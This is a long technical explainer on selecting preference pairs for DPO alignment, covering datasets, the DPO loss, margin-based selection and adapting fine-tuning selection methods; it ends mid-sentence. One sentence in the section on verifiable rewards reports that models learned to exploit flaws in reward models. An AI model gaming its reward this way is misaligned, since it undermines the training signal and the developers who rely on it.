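# Selecting preference data for aligning language models with DPO and similar methods

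## Preference pairs, DPO and the selection task

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate given responses, and aims to make the model's answers more helpful, truthful or harmless than imitation alone would. A popular method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons with a loss much like that of an ordinary classifier.

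Public preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons of uneven quality, so not all of them may be worth training on. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) both found that training on a tenth of a dataset can produce a better chat model than training on all of it, though they selected that tenth by nearly opposite rules. Nearly all the evidence on data selection, including theirs, comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters. DPO itself is used mostly on open models. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training, finds it in the recipes of open models such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 but seldom at the frontier, where most labs have the engineers to use methods that can achieve better results.

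### Where preference pairs come from

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example of a preference pair whose prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish and adds, "Start each sentence with the letter g." The chosen response begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow, Gleaming scales in water's glow" and keeps to the letter g throughout. The rejected response begins "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", which breaks the condition with its first word. Lambert generated both responses with GPT-4.5-Preview, sending the request once with the condition and once without it, and used the version with the condition as the pair's prompt. Each training example is a triplet of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, but most researchers call it a "pair".

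A program could check that label by looking at initial letters. Most labels depend on someone's judgement, and "chosen" then means only that the response was judged better than the other one in the pair, so both may be wrong or both may be excellent.

For a long time, people judged which response was better. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), raters chatted with a model and rated their preference between two replies on an eight-step scale. Training used only which reply they preferred, so near ties counted the same as clear wins. In the TL;DR dataset, people compared summaries of Reddit posts.

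Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a language model as the rater in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to grade every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw the four answers to a prompt together so that it would grade them consistently. The grades yield 340,025 comparisons, but the version common in DPO studies has already been cut to one pair per prompt, about 61,000 in all, before any selection method is applied. Each pair contains the top-rated answer and a lower-rated one, which Lambert says is chosen at random. Qi and colleagues describe the second as the lowest-rated answer, which would leave fewer pairs with similar ratings.

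Votes are a third source. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a Reddit comment counts as preferred over another under the same post if it was posted later but has a higher score. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, the timing condition is there because earlier comments collect votes by being visible for longer. In one post, a user asks for a quick way to break raspberries down into single seeds. One reply suggests an enzyme that dissolves the tissue, and the other remarks that raspberry stains on a dress soon fade. The more useful of two such replies will not always have the higher score, and since Reddit shows the running score to everyone, an early lead can attract further votes.

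| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (one pair per prompt) | 61,135 | GPT-4's grades |
| SHP | 385,563 | Reddit votes |
| Skywork | about 77,000 | synthetic labels |
| HH-RLHF | 86,372 | human raters |
| TL;DR | 92,858 | human raters |

These sizes come from Deng and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Stanford. The reported size of HH-RLHF varies between papers. Cui and colleagues list 118,263 pairs for its helpfulness part alone.

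### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

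$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and DPO depends on that fact.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model $\pi_\theta$ to earn high reward while staying near a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

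$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has a known optimum. With the prompt and the response left out of the notation, it is $\pi^*=e^{r/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/Z$. It consists of the reference model's probabilities, each scaled up or down according to reward, with $Z$ making them sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

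$$r=\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\log Z\big)$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and only language-model probabilities remain. DPO puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. Write $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the log-probability that a response to the prompt has gained over the reference model. For one pair the loss is

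$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]$$

The quantity $\beta\,g(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. The difference $m$ between the two implicit rewards is the implicit margin, which some papers call the reward gap.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Deng and colleagues used for most of their runs, a margin of 3 means that the chosen response has gained 30 more units of log-probability over the reference model than the rejected one has. UltraFeedback responses average about 305 tokens, so this is roughly a tenth of a unit per token. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger change in log-probability to produce the same margin, so the model moves further from the reference. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01 on 6,000 selected pairs, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points.

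The gradient of the loss shows what a single pair does to the model. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $1-\sigma(m)$, which equals $\sigma(-m)$, so the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $g(y)$ is just the gradient of the response's log-probability under the model in training. Inserting the definition of $m$ gives

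$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta\, g(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\, g(y_l)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient and so along the bracketed direction, which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the model ranks the two responses wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

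The size of a pair's update depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients as well as on the weight. Two nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, so the pair changes the model little even when its weight is large. Training can lower a pair's loss only by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. As Lambert points out, the chosen response can therefore become less probable during training as long as the rejected one falls faster, and this can happen in real runs of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model.

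Three imaginary pairs, with $\beta$ already included in the margin, show how unevenly DPO treats its data.

| Pair | Implicit margin $m$ | Probability of the recorded preference, $\sigma(m)$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| C | −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

The model already ranks A's responses as the label does, so further training on A changes little. On B, the model favors neither response. C has more than eighteen times the weight of A, but its label may be right or wrong. The model may have something to learn from C, for instance that a plausible answer contains a common error, or the rater may have made a mistake. If the remark about raspberry stains had collected more votes than the enzyme answer, SHP would record it as chosen, and a model that sensibly ranked the enzyme answer first would show a negative margin.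 Deng and colleagues treat such mistakes as random noise added to the true difference in reward, so a modest error can flip the label when the true difference is small. The loss does not distinguish a hard example from a wrong label, since both can have a margin of −2 and receive the weight 0.88. This is one reason selection methods disagree on which of A, B and C to keep.

### Three kinds of margin

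Before preference training starts, the model and the reference model are identical, so the implicit margin $m$ is 0 for every pair and the whole dataset looks like B. Ranking pairs by implicit margin therefore requires a model that has already had some preference training. Deng and colleagues made one by running DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,000 random pairs. Qi and colleagues used an existing DPO-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, together with its SFT checkpoint.

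Papers also differ in where they put $\beta$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) include it in the margin, as in the formula above, in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. Deng and colleagues leave it out, and Qi and colleagues include it and then multiply by it again inside the loss. Multiplying every margin by the same constant does not change the ranking, so a rule such as "keep the top 10%" is unaffected. A fixed cut-off depends on the scale of the margin, so it can be reused from another paper only after checking how that paper defines the margin.

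The external margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, with both scores coming from a separate reward model or a grading language model. A negative margin means the rejected response scored higher, contrary to the label. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the external and implicit margins, with some pairs strongly positive on one and strongly negative on the other.

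The reference margin needs no preference training and no second scorer. It is the difference between the two responses in log-probability per token under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The division matters because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120, and the rejected one 50 tokens and −50. The raw difference is −70, most of it due to length, while the reference margin is −1.2 minus −1.0, or −0.2. A negative value means that the model, as it stands before preference training, finds the rejected response the more natural text. It carries no information about quality as such.

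### The selection problem

Let $D$ be a set of $N$ pairs and $k$ the number one is willing to train on. Write $\theta(S)$ for the model that comes out of training on a subset $S$, with the starting model, the loss and all settings held fixed, and $v$ for the measure of success. The task is to find

$$S^*=\arg\max_{S\subset D,\ |S|=k} v\big(\theta(S)\big)$$

The share $k/N$ is the selection ratio. The best subset depends on the target model, which is the model that training starts from, and on $v$, since the best subset for pleasant conversation may not be the best for safety or arithmetic.

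Trying all the subsets is infeasible, as the number of ways to pick 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback's 61,135 has more than 8,000 digits. Even measuring the contribution of one pair takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues start from its leave-one-out effect, which is the value of $v$ after training on everything minus the value after training on everything except that pair. Computing this for every pair in UltraFeedback would take 61,136 training runs, or about 63 years at the nine hours per run that Deng and colleagues needed for a model of 8 billion parameters on four GPUs. These effects would still not be enough to choose a good subset, because if two pairs are near-duplicates, dropping either one does no harm, while dropping both might.

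So most methods take a shortcut. They use one or more models to give each pair a score meant to track its value, then keep the $k$ pairs with the best scores. The natural way to test whether the scores track value is to compare training on the selected pairs with training on a random subset of the same size.

Selection leaves the pairs and the loss unchanged, unlike some related methods. Reweighting keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. DPO already does some of this through $\sigma(-m)$, and variants of the loss go further. Conservative DPO assumes that some share of the labels is wrong and softens its target to match, while offset DPO requires a wider margin where the preference is stronger. Selection is the extreme case of reweighting, with weights of 0 and 1 fixed in advance, except that a dropped pair also takes no training time.

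Other work changes how the pairs are created. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, list the common techniques: sampling several responses and keeping the best or worst of them, having annotators rewrite a response, and using on-policy responses, which come from the model being trained. The first technique overlaps with selection, because keeping two of five responses is itself a choice. For example, Llama-UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Deng and colleagues use, has UltraFeedback's prompts but replaces both responses with the highest- and lowest-scoring of five samples from a Llama model.

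Relabelling keeps the texts in a pair but reconsiders which response is better. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scores 500 random UltraFeedback examples to examine whether merging four separate grades into a single verdict hides a choice between helpfulness and safety. A selection method can keep or drop pair C, whereas a relabeller who decided that the rater had made a mistake would swap the two responses. The margin would then become +2 and the weight would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

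### How studies score the trained model

For chat models, the usual choice of $v$ is AlpacaEval 2. The trained model answers the benchmark's 805 prompts, and a stronger model, the judge, compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, GPT-4-1106-preview. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer. Because judges tend to favor longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this bias.

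Win rates are hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. The first AlpacaEval uses the same prompts but compares a model's answers with those of the older text-davinci-003. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on all of UltraFeedback won 81% of comparisons against the older opponent, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs won 15% against the newer one.

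RewardBench instead measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model gets the item right when it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. The items cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A subset that is good for one benchmark can be poor for the other, though such scores are noisy. On the Skywork data, Qi and colleagues trained chat models with DPO and reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, using either all the pairs or the tenth they had selected. Training on the selected tenth gave a better chat model (a length-controlled win rate of 20.6% against 18.1%) but a worse reward model (an accuracy of 75.9% against 78.1%).

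## Why preference data selection has been studied less than selection for fine-tuning

Researchers who propose methods for selecting preference pairs tend to begin by noting how little earlier work there is. Deng and colleagues called data selection a "largely overlooked" aspect of DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) contrasted the established selection principles for pre-training and SFT with the "implicit and superficial" ones for preference training. Qi and colleagues found that most existing methods targeted instruction tuning, the common form of SFT that pairs each instruction with one answer. In a paper for ICLR 2026, *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues still described the topic as understudied.

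These statements deserve some skepticism, since a paper looks more original when little prior work seems to exist. Qi and colleagues presented their method as the first to select preference data by difficulty, yet they cite Gao and colleagues, who had already ranked preference pairs that way.

Surveys are better evidence because their writers had no selection method to promote. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak et al., 2024) has about three pages on instruction tuning and two on preference training, but the sections differ more in content than in length. The instruction tuning pages include a series of methods that score examples and keep the best. The preference training pages mostly describe how people built datasets, for instance by requiring a minimum number of Reddit votes or by sampling several responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Albalak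 and colleagues called selection methods for this stage "very nascent".

The imbalance is clearer in later surveys. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites 25 works in its section on data selection and describes only one of them as work on preference alignment. Instruction tuning also has its own survey, *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), which sorts methods by whether they measure quality, diversity or importance. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys alignment data specifically, but covers selection by margin or uncertainty in only two paragraphs. Those paragraphs name nine works, two of which change the loss instead of choosing data.

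### Selection for fine-tuning since 2023

Research on selecting fine-tuning data began to grow quickly in 2023 with LIMA, a model that performed strongly after training on only 1,000 examples that people had carefully curated. Much of the work that followed tried to automate that selection.

One approach was to have a stronger model grade the data. In AlpaGasus, ChatGPT scored the examples in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and Luo and colleagues report that training on 17% of the data gave results comparable to training on the full set. Albalak and colleagues describe a similar effort in which GPT-4 removed answers that looked wrong from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. Training on the rest produced a model of similar quality with two-thirds of the compute.

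Other researchers looked at what the target model itself finds hard. The Instruction-Following Difficulty score, also from 2023, lets a model pick out the examples that matter most for its own training. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) combined complexity, quality and diversity in one procedure. With 6,000 selected examples, its models matched or beat open models that had trained on more than ten times as much data. (The "alignment" in the title refers to SFT, which is one reason why the two literatures are easy to confuse.)

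Gradient methods followed in 2024. LESS, the best known, selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a small validation set, on the theory that training on them improves the ability the validation set measures. Research in this area continues with *Data-DPO* (2026), which selects SFT examples despite its name. It takes single training steps on the target model to find which examples help more, then trains a reward model on those comparisons to rate the rest.

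### Explanations for the delay

Timing accounts for part of the gap, though this is an inference from publication dates. LIMA and DPO both date from 2023, so researchers could not have tested selection for DPO much earlier than they did for SFT. Some large preference datasets were already public, including SHP and HH-RLHF from 2022, but before DPO, testing a subset of pairs usually required both steps of RLHF. DPO was less than a year old when Albalak and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Timing does not explain the further year before the methods of Deng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues appeared in 2025.

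The best-documented explanation is that many researchers were changing the loss function that year. Deng and colleagues cite nine papers that modify the DPO objective. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption to reduce overfitting. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each response, rather than pairs of responses. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model.

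Researchers often changed the loss even when they had identified a problem in the data. For example, some chosen responses are far better than the rejected ones, while others are only slightly better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten methods that address this problem. Six offset, rescale or reweight the loss, and one of those six also filters the data. Three train on easy pairs before hard ones, and only one relies on filtering alone.

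None of these researchers explains why the field has favored new losses, but convenience may be one reason. Researchers can test a new loss on a standard dataset, and if everyone uses the same dataset, they can reuse published scores. Gao and colleagues, for example, took their results for IPO and KTO from the SimPO paper instead of training those models again. Researchers who change the data may have to train the older methods on the new subset too to make a fair comparison.

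Much selection was also done under other names. Albalak and colleagues observed that the line between generating and selecting data is often blurred in preference training, and that labelling companies commonly filter data before delivering it but document little of this filtering. Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, went through six rounds of post-training. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), each round sampled several responses per prompt and used a reward model to filter them before SFT and DPO. Llama-UltraFeedback, which uses the best and worst of five responses, is another example.

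*MAPES* (2026), for example, trains on about 36% of the pairs it starts with, yet describes the steps that select them as preprocessing. It starts from the one-pair-per-prompt version of UltraFeedback, which has roughly 61,000 pairs. Requirements on ratings and length leave 43,080, and a rule that the chosen response must beat the rejected one on at least one of four values leaves 37,663. After setting aside 2,000 pairs for validation, the procedure reduces the group for each value to the size of the smallest, 5,457 pairs, for a total of 21,828. All the methods compared in the paper train on these same pairs, so the comparison doesn't test whether the filtering helped.

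Gao and colleagues instead attribute the gap to an assumption among earlier researchers that any correctly labelled pair was worth training on. They infer this from studies that looked for mislabelled pairs, noisy feedback or disagreement between annotators but did not ask whether the remaining pairs were useful. The inference is plausible, because wrong labels were a large enough problem to keep researchers busy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to re-score five open preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. Gao and colleagues later found that difficult pairs can hurt training even when their labels seem correct.

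The compute needed to score preference pairs does little to explain why selection has been studied less for preference data than for fine-tuning. Computing a pair's implicit margin takes four forward passes, because each of the two responses has to go through two versions of the model, one from before preference training and one from after. An epoch of DPO takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes per pair: two through the frozen reference model, two through the model in training, and four for the backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Scoring a whole dataset with models as large as the target therefore takes about half as much compute as one epoch, and smaller scorers take less.

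Preparing the scorer can take much more compute. Gao and colleagues trained six extra models on half the data each, equivalent to three full epochs, before the final run. Deng and colleagues needed only 2,000 pairs to prepare theirs. Researchers studied selection for SFT even when scoring took a lot of compute. LESS, for example, computes gradients for its candidate examples.

Testing a selection rule takes more work because it requires training a model on each subset. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the scarcity of systematic comparisons between preference datasets to the large amount of computation required and a lack of detailed quality annotations. They were discussing whole datasets, so applying their explanation to subsets is a small extrapolation.

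Another difficulty is that a comparison has no single correct answer to score against. GPT-4 could remove wrong answers from FLAN because many FLAN tasks have right ones. A preference label usually records only a judgement, so it is less clear what a "good" pair would be. Albalak and colleagues similarly attribute the simplicity of selection methods in this area to the vague goals of preference training. Wibisono and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as true by definition. The difference from SFT data is one of degree, since many SFT examples, such as a request for a story, have no single right answer either, and researchers still had ChatGPT grade instruction data.

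Finally, most leading labs do not publish their preference pairs. Djuhera and colleagues document this and mention licensing and intellectual property as common reasons. Secrecy limits what outsiders can study, but it does not explain why preference data selection has been studied less than SFT data selection, because the labs generally keep their SFT data private too. It does make the gap hard to measure, since some labs may have been selecting pairs carefully for years without describing how.

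### Earlier work and the papers since 2025

The claim of neglect holds best for the question of which pairs from a finished, labelled dataset to use for DPO. Researchers had been working on related questions for some time. In active preference learning, an algorithm chooses which responses to send to an annotator, to make better use of a limited labelling budget. Muldrew and colleagues combined this idea with DPO in 2024. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, later tested the approach on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little gain over random choice. Zhang and colleagues cite work on adaptive labelling for reward models and on simple metrics for comparing preference datasets.

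Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filtered labelled pairs for reward models, keeping those with a large difference in reward between the two responses. On three open models, this improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them, and the result also held for DPO.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* presented a filter built for DPO itself in April 2024, about ten months before the paper by Deng and colleagues. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model in training answers each prompt, and the method drops the pair if a reward model scores that answer above the dataset's chosen response. The idea is that a model improves little by imitating an answer worse than its own.

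At least ten studies of how to choose or filter preference pairs have appeared since the start of 2025, and the newer ones use more than a single margin. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) trains a small reward model for each aspect of preference. It also reports the combined GPU hours for selection and training, so readers can check whether selection saved time. *DEFT* (2026) ranks examples by a score that requires no parameter updates. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) keeps examples on which several evaluators agree. Training on its 1,871 selected examples improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but results on Llama were mixed.

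By late 2026, preference data selection is much closer to SFT data selection in research activity, though no one seems to have counted the papers on each. The two fields differ more in how much is settled. SFT researchers broadly agree that small, high-quality and varied datasets can work well, while researchers who study preference pairs still disagree on whether to keep the easy ones or the hard ones. Wibisono and colleagues give the contradictory findings on this question as the reason for their study.

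### The shift to checkable rewards

Much of post-training has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model receives a reward when a program confirms its result, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. *G3PO* (2026) says this shift happened because models learned to exploit flaws in reward models and because answers in fields such as mathematics are unambiguously right or wrong.

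Frontier models now rely less on DPO as a result. Lambert and Timbers describe the typical open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Their outlines of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, all from 2026, mention no DPO stage, though the outlines are brief and may have left out a small one. Outside that group, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes Japanese open models that still go through DPO after SFT, with a separate public preference dataset for each of two model sizes.

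RLVR has also given selection researchers another kind of data to work on. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) chooses training problems without a trial run, and it cites earlier evidence that even one well-chosen problem can substantially improve reasoning. This may have drawn some researchers away from preference pairs, but papers on selecting pairs kept appearing into July 2026, so interest has not visibly collapsed. Programs also cannot check whether a reply is tactful or an explanation is clear, and *G3PO* combines checkable rewards with preferences.

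## Adapting fine-tuning selection methods to preference pairs

In most published tests with DPO, selection methods designed for fine-tuning data have chosen preference pairs about as well as random selection, or worse. These methods evaluate single answers, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and much of what makes an answer look valuable on its own cancels out in a pair.

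### How the fine-tuning methods score data

Difficulty methods look for examples that the model has not yet mastered. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the Instruction-Following Difficulty score (IFD), which compares how well a model predicts an answer with and without the prompt:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{s(y\mid x)}{s(y)}$$

Here $s(y\mid x)$ is the average loss per token on the answer when the model is given the prompt, and $s(y)$ is the same loss without the prompt. If the prompt lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.8, the IFD is 0.4 and the model already uses the prompt well. If the loss falls only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9 and the model has more to learn. Li and colleagues keep the examples with high scores, except those above 1, where the prompt makes the answer harder to predict and so the answer probably doesn't match the prompt.

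A 7-billion-parameter Llama model computed the IFD scores after brief training on 1,000 varied examples. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred the model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca 49 times and the model trained on all of it 26 times. Training on the examples with the lowest IFD gave worse results than training on random ones.

Diversity methods score a set of examples instead of each example separately. Repetitive text compresses well, so ZIP (2024) builds a subset in rounds, each time adding examples that keep the whole subset hard to compress. DiverseEvol (2023) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. In each round it adds the examples farthest from those already selected, and it updates the embeddings as the model trains. Diversity may not be enough even for fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues grouped instructions into clusters and sampled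 from each cluster, the trained models were about as good as models trained on random data.

Distribution matching starts from a set of target examples, such as the kind of questions the model should answer well. DSIR (2023) counts short word sequences and samples training examples in proportion to how much more typical they are of the target than of the full dataset. TSDS (2024) compares embeddings instead, and penalises redundancy to avoid selecting many near-copies.

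LESS also needs target examples, but compares their effects on the model. The method, from Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, builds on a simple approximation. If the model takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on a training example $z$, its loss on a validation example $z'$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(z'),\,\nabla\ell(z)\big\rangle$$

The validation loss therefore falls most when the two gradients point the same way. But gradients change during training, and how they change depends on the data selected. So Xia and colleagues first train on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, then add up the gradient similarities at the checkpoints from that run. They also replace the raw training gradient with the update that the Adam optimiser would make, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

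The fine-tuning loss averages over tokens, which tends to give short answers larger gradients, so the formula above would favor short answers. Xia and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the gradients, and this change matters for preference data. Training on the top 5% of the data often beat training on the full dataset in tests of knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning.

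NICE (2025) extends LESS to goals that cannot be differentiated, such as a judge's score. It samples answers from the model, scores them and estimates which changes to the parameters would make high-scoring answers more likely.

### What changes when answers come in pairs

Write $G_w$ and $G_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Each consists of a part $C$ that the two have in common and a part $D$ by which they differ:

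$$G_w=C+D,\qquad G_l=C-D$$

Fine-tuning on the chosen response moves the model along $C+D$, while DPO moves it along $G_w-G_l=2D$ because the common part $C$ cancels. Two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic, a language and much of their content, which can make $C$ much larger than $D$. A score based on the chosen response then mostly measures $C$, which DPO does not train on.

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at arithmetic and is deciding between two preference pairs. In the discount pair, the prompt asks for 15% off a price. Both responses calculate it correctly, and the chosen one adds a friendly closing line. In the soup pair, the prompt asks for a recipe for six people. The chosen response scales the quantities correctly, and the rejected one gets them wrong. Suppose also that the model has only two parameters, one for arithmetic and one for everything else,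 and that the direction of improvement on the validation set is (1, 0).

| Pair | $G_w$ | $G_l$ | $G_w-G_l$ | Score from the chosen response | Score from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Soup | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |

Scoring only the chosen responses ranks the discount pair first because its chosen response contains more arithmetic. But a model trained on that pair with DPO would learn only the friendly closing line. The soup pair teaches arithmetic, although it looks like cooking data. Using cosine similarity does not fix the ranking. The discount pair scores 0.95 and the soup pair 0.45 when only the chosen responses are compared, but the scores are 0 and 1 when the pairs are compared. A pair can therefore be useless even if both responses are excellent, or useful even if the chosen response is mediocre.

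The labels in a preference pair matter as much as the texts. If someone swapped the labels of the soup pair, its score would go from 2 to −2 and DPO would teach the model to get quantities wrong. The two texts would still compress exactly as well, and an embedding that averages over both responses would not change. DSIR's score for the chosen response would hardly change, because a correct and an incorrect soup recipe contain nearly the same words. When we apply a text-based score to fine-tuning data, we can at least assume that the model should imitate the text.

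Preference pairs can also overlap. The four answers to an UltraFeedback prompt yield up to six pairs, but these contain only three independent update directions, because the differences between the first answer and each of the other three determine the rest by subtraction. A method that scores pairs one at a time can select several that share the same outstanding response, which then counts several times. UltraFeedback versions with one pair per prompt avoid this, but in SHP a popular comment can appear in many pairs. Researchers need to split such data into training and test sets by prompt, or the test set will include responses that the model has already seen.

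### Ways to adapt the scores

The easiest option is to score only the chosen response, because every fine-tuning selection method then works unchanged. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) adapts DSIR, TSDS, LESS and NICE this way. Because this approach ignores the rejected response, the scores don't measure what a model would learn from the pair.

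Another option, suited to methods that give each text a number, is to score both responses and subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the result. The difference doesn't show how high the scores were, so two responses with an IFD of 0.9 give the same result, zero, as two with an IFD of 0.3. Subtraction also turns some fine-tuning scores into the margins that preference researchers use. If a model grades answers, as ChatGPT did for AlpacaGasus, the difference between two grades is an external margin. The difference between two losses from the numerator of IFD is the reference margin, apart from its sign. Subtracting DSIR's scores on a logarithmic scale could also identify pairs whose chosen response resembles the target more than the rejected one does.

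Subtraction makes less sense for ZIP, because ZIP measures how compressible a whole set is. ZIP can instead compress the full text of each triplet, and DiverseEvol or TSDS can embed it. This keeps all the text but loses the distinction between chosen and rejected responses, and the results tend to depend mostly on topic. A set that looks diverse may cover many topics but teach the model the same preference for longer answers in all of them.

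Embedding each response separately and subtracting the embeddings comes closer to what DPO learns. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) represent each pair by this difference and argue that pairs whose differences point the same way are redundant. Subtraction largely removes the topic, but it can also remove small edits that matter. For example, one wrong digit in a 300-token answer barely changes the average embedding. Their method later squares the main coordinates, which removes the sign again, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses makes no difference on those coordinates. This does no harm if the labels are reliable and the aim is only to cover many kinds of difference.

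The natural way to adapt LESS and NICE is to replace the fine-tuning gradient with the gradient of the DPO loss. This keeps both the contrast between the two responses and the preference label. It takes more computation because each pair requires gradients for two responses. LESS also needs a new validation set of preference pairs, while NICE can keep its target if a reward model or judge supplies the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built their 2025 method on influence computed from the pair loss.

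Even this version loses information if it keeps the cosine similarity. With plain gradient descent, the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ changes only the magnitude of a pair's gradient, so the cosine removes its effect. A pair of nearly identical responses, whose small difference may be mostly noise, would then count as much as a pair of clearly different ones. LESS uses the cosine to correct for short responses having larger gradients, but DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens instead of averaging them, so long responses tend to have larger gradients. Someone adapting LESS would have to decide again how to handle length.

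### Unpaired labels

KTO, which trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, avoids some of these problems. With $r$ for the log-probability that the response has gained over the reference model, *Less Data, Better Alignment* gives the loss as

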